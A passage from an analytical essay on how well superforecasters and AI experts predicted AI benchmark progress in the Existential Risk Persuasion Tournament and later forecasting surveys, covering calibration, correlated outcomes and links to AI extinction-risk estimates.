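5% × (100 − 92.3)/(100 − 92) = 4.8%.

The participant's probability more than halves between 90 and 92.3, so a small difference in the resolved score matters a great deal this near the top of a forecast.

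The institute may also have averaged participants' probabilities. Suppose five experts put the probability of the outcome at 1%, 3%, 5%, 36% and 80%. Their mean is 25% but their median is 5%, so the typical expert could have been as surprised as the superforecasters.

### Why one outcome is not enough

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answered 38 numerical questions, two or three of the answers should be so high that the forecaster had given values at least that high a chance of 7.2% or less, and two or three should be equally surprising on the low side. The MMLU question alone cannot show whether its answer was one of these expected surprises or a sign of bias.

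The outcome is somewhat stronger evidence about which group had the better view of AI progress. The experts gave it 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had considered the two groups equally likely to be right should now favour the experts by 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 78%. That is a moderate shift, and the experts could still be badly calibrated.

To test calibration properly, researchers record the percentile at which each true answer fell in the forecast. If the forecasters are well calibrated, those percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions. The MMLU answer fell at about the 93rd percentile for the superforecasters and the 75th for the experts.

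Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran this test on 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The forecasts showed no bias overall because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled. When Prieto separated the questions by type, benchmark scores had come out higher than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers had come out lower.

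Prieto doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI progress. For example, one set of questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The benchmark result is more relevant. Most of the questions closed before or shortly after the release of GPT-4, so forecasters on another platform were already underestimating benchmark scores by then. This makes the XPT's miss less likely to be bad luck with a single model.

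### Four AI outcomes

The institute gives the same kind of probability for three other AI outcomes. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of understanding long passages. The last row before the average covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
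| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a well-calibrated forecaster, these probabilities would average about 50% over many questions, because the outcome would fall above the median as often as below it. All eight are below 50%, so the experts also underestimated progress, though by less.

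If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be the product of their probabilities. For the superforecasters, that is

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or 0.003%, about one in 32,000. The experts' figures give 0.2%, or one in 500. Numbers this small would make bad luck a very poor explanation.

The outcomes are not independent, though, because general improvements to language models raise scores on many tests at once. The forecasts also shared assumptions. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes one team's rationale that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, because developers were running short of training text. Anyone who believed that had a reason to forecast low scores on every language test.

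The probability that all four events happen cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, an Olympiad gold. It is therefore at most 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. It would reach those limits only if an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three outcomes.

A simple example shows how far a shared cause can move the answer. Suppose a superforecaster saw a 10% chance of very fast AI progress, and thought that in that case the outcomes in the table had chances of 70%, 60%, 90% and 20%. Suppose also that slower progress made each of them unlikely enough to match the overall probabilities in the table. The chance of all four is then

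0.10 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.8%,

because slower progress adds almost nothing. That is about 240 times the figure for independent events, but still low enough to suggest that the superforecasters gave fast progress too little weight.

### Choosing the questions afterwards

The institute highlighted these four outcomes after it knew the answers, so they look more surprising as a set than four outcomes picked in advance would. The Olympiad question was also about the year in which AI would win gold, so only an early win could have settled it by mid-2025. Without one, the question would have stayed open, and forecasters who expected a later date would have received no credit yet. Leaving this question out raises the averages to 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts. The upper limits on the joint probability rise to 7.2% and 21.4%, and an event with a 21.4% chance is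 not very surprising.

The tournament's other AI questions help show whether the four are typical. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares forecasts on several of them with Epoch's estimates. The price of computing in 2023 was already below the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Some participants had used old data and unknowingly forecast a future price above the current one. Spending on the largest training run also passed the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 a year early.

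A third question was about how quickly developers would reduce the computing power needed to train an image classifier. The superforecasters' medians implied that it would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, whereas Epoch estimated from past data that it had been halving every nine months. The superforecasters may still prove right, since progress could slow.

These comparisons rely on Epoch's estimates rather than the tournament's official answers, and too few AI experts answered the questions for Hadshar to analyse their forecasts separately. Still, all three comparisons suggest that the superforecasters underestimated the changes, so the four highlighted outcomes do not look unrepresentative. They are also consistent with a shared cause, because cheaper computing, more spending and more efficient training all lead to better models.

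### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The experts' advantage on AI did not make them more accurate overall. The institute found that the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of that size moves a forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 57th. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

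The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate in that field. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more of the technologies they work on, and AI progressed even faster than its specialists expected.

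Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to the 84th percentile. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't correct an error that most of the group shares. On MMLU, both groups' medians were too low.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. There is weak evidence that the medians did slightly better than assuming no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The top MMLU score rose much faster. If the answer was 92.3%, a forecast of no change would have been about 25 points too low, while the two extrapolations worked out earlier, 86% and 94.5%, would have missed by about six and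 two points.

A habit of expecting little change may explain how the superforecasters could have a good general record and still do badly on AI. This habit works on most questions about the next two years, but it leads to large errors when the quantity being forecast is improving quickly.

### Does accuracy on AI carry over to estimates of risk?

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3.9%. The experts did better on all four AI outcomes, which could be a reason to trust their risk estimate more. The forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* draws the opposite conclusion from earlier research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped to run the XPT. It cites his finding that superforecasters predict better than domain experts, and argues that readers should revise their views on AI risk accordingly. A commenter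 replied that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, had published much higher estimates.

The tournament's data support neither inference. When the institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy, the more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence about AI because the accuracy scores also covered weapons and energy, and someone could be a poor judge of hydrogen prices but a good judge of AI. Scores on the AI questions alone would not identify good judges of AI very reliably either, because there were few such questions and their outcomes had causes in common.

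It is also unclear whether the people most worried about AI were the ones who foresaw the high scores. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near term. These proponents also overestimated other participants' long-range risk forecasts.

A risk estimate depends on more than the speed of progress. In simplified form,

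risk = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance that it causes extinction if it does.

Benchmark scores bear mainly on the first term, the chance that powerful AI arrives. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of arrival this century at 50% and the chance of extinction given arrival at 1%, for a total risk of 0.5%. Even if the sceptic sees fast progress and becomes certain of arrival, the estimate only doubles to 1%, below the experts' 3.9%. To go higher, the sceptic would also have to change their mind about what powerful AI would do, or believe that an earlier arrival leaves too little time to make it safe.

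There is some evidence that the superforecasters' scepticism did not come mainly from their short-run forecasts. Hadshar entered their median forecasts of computing prices, spending and efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power for "transformative" AI. "Transformative" here means making the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model gave a probability of about 35% that such AI would arrive by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. They would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions, so more accurate forecasts of prices and spending might not have changed their answer much.

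The experts' long-range forecasts were also inconsistent. In the survey at the end of the tournament, their median was 16% for transformative AI by 2070 but 10% for the same rate of growth by 2100. The probability for 2100 cannot be lower, because that period includes all the years up to 2070. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.75% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. The experts who completed that survey had also given a median of 16.9% for 2100 in the main tournament. If a group's answer can drop from 16.9% to 10% when the question is repeated, a good result on a two-year benchmark forecast is a poor guide to how reliable its extinction estimate is.

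### Later forecasts

Forecasters have since had many chances to adjust, and some have done well. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Most of these people found the survey through AI Digest, a site about AI progress. Their median predictions were close to the actual results on most of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
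|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they assumed the test would saturate quickly. Their Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low. Several had thought companies would avoid publishing a high score for fear of drawing attention to their models' hacking abilities.

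Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the truth 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals did, with an average of about 81%. That looks like very good calibration, but it comes from only five outcomes. Forecasts of the same score by 149 people are not 149 separate tests, because one surprise affects them all. Only 58% of the participants' intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure of $30.4 billion, and the median forecast was $16 billion.

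These forecasters differed from the XPT's participants in ways that probably helped them. They were forecasting only one year ahead, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. OpenAI also announced its model o3 while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. As in the XPT, accuracy had little to do with long-range beliefs, since people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

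Other forecasts from 2025 were also much too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including some Todd had made for LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the same institute as the XPT. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. But the actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

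Todd found the same order as in the XPT. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Researchers could also be far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

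Todd was writing in October 2026, before many of the forecasts were due, so underestimates are easier to find than overestimates, as with the Olympiad question. A record can already have passed a forecast for December, but a record that is still below the forecast may still reach it. This imbalance cannot explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath, where the score was already almost three times Todd's forecast.

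The two reviews also show that forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. The AI Digest respondents had expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Months later, most of the LEAP panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Different starting scores may explain part of the gap. OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3, but o3's best result in Epoch AI's own tests was closer to 19%.

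Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's own predictions were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd had also thought of gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.
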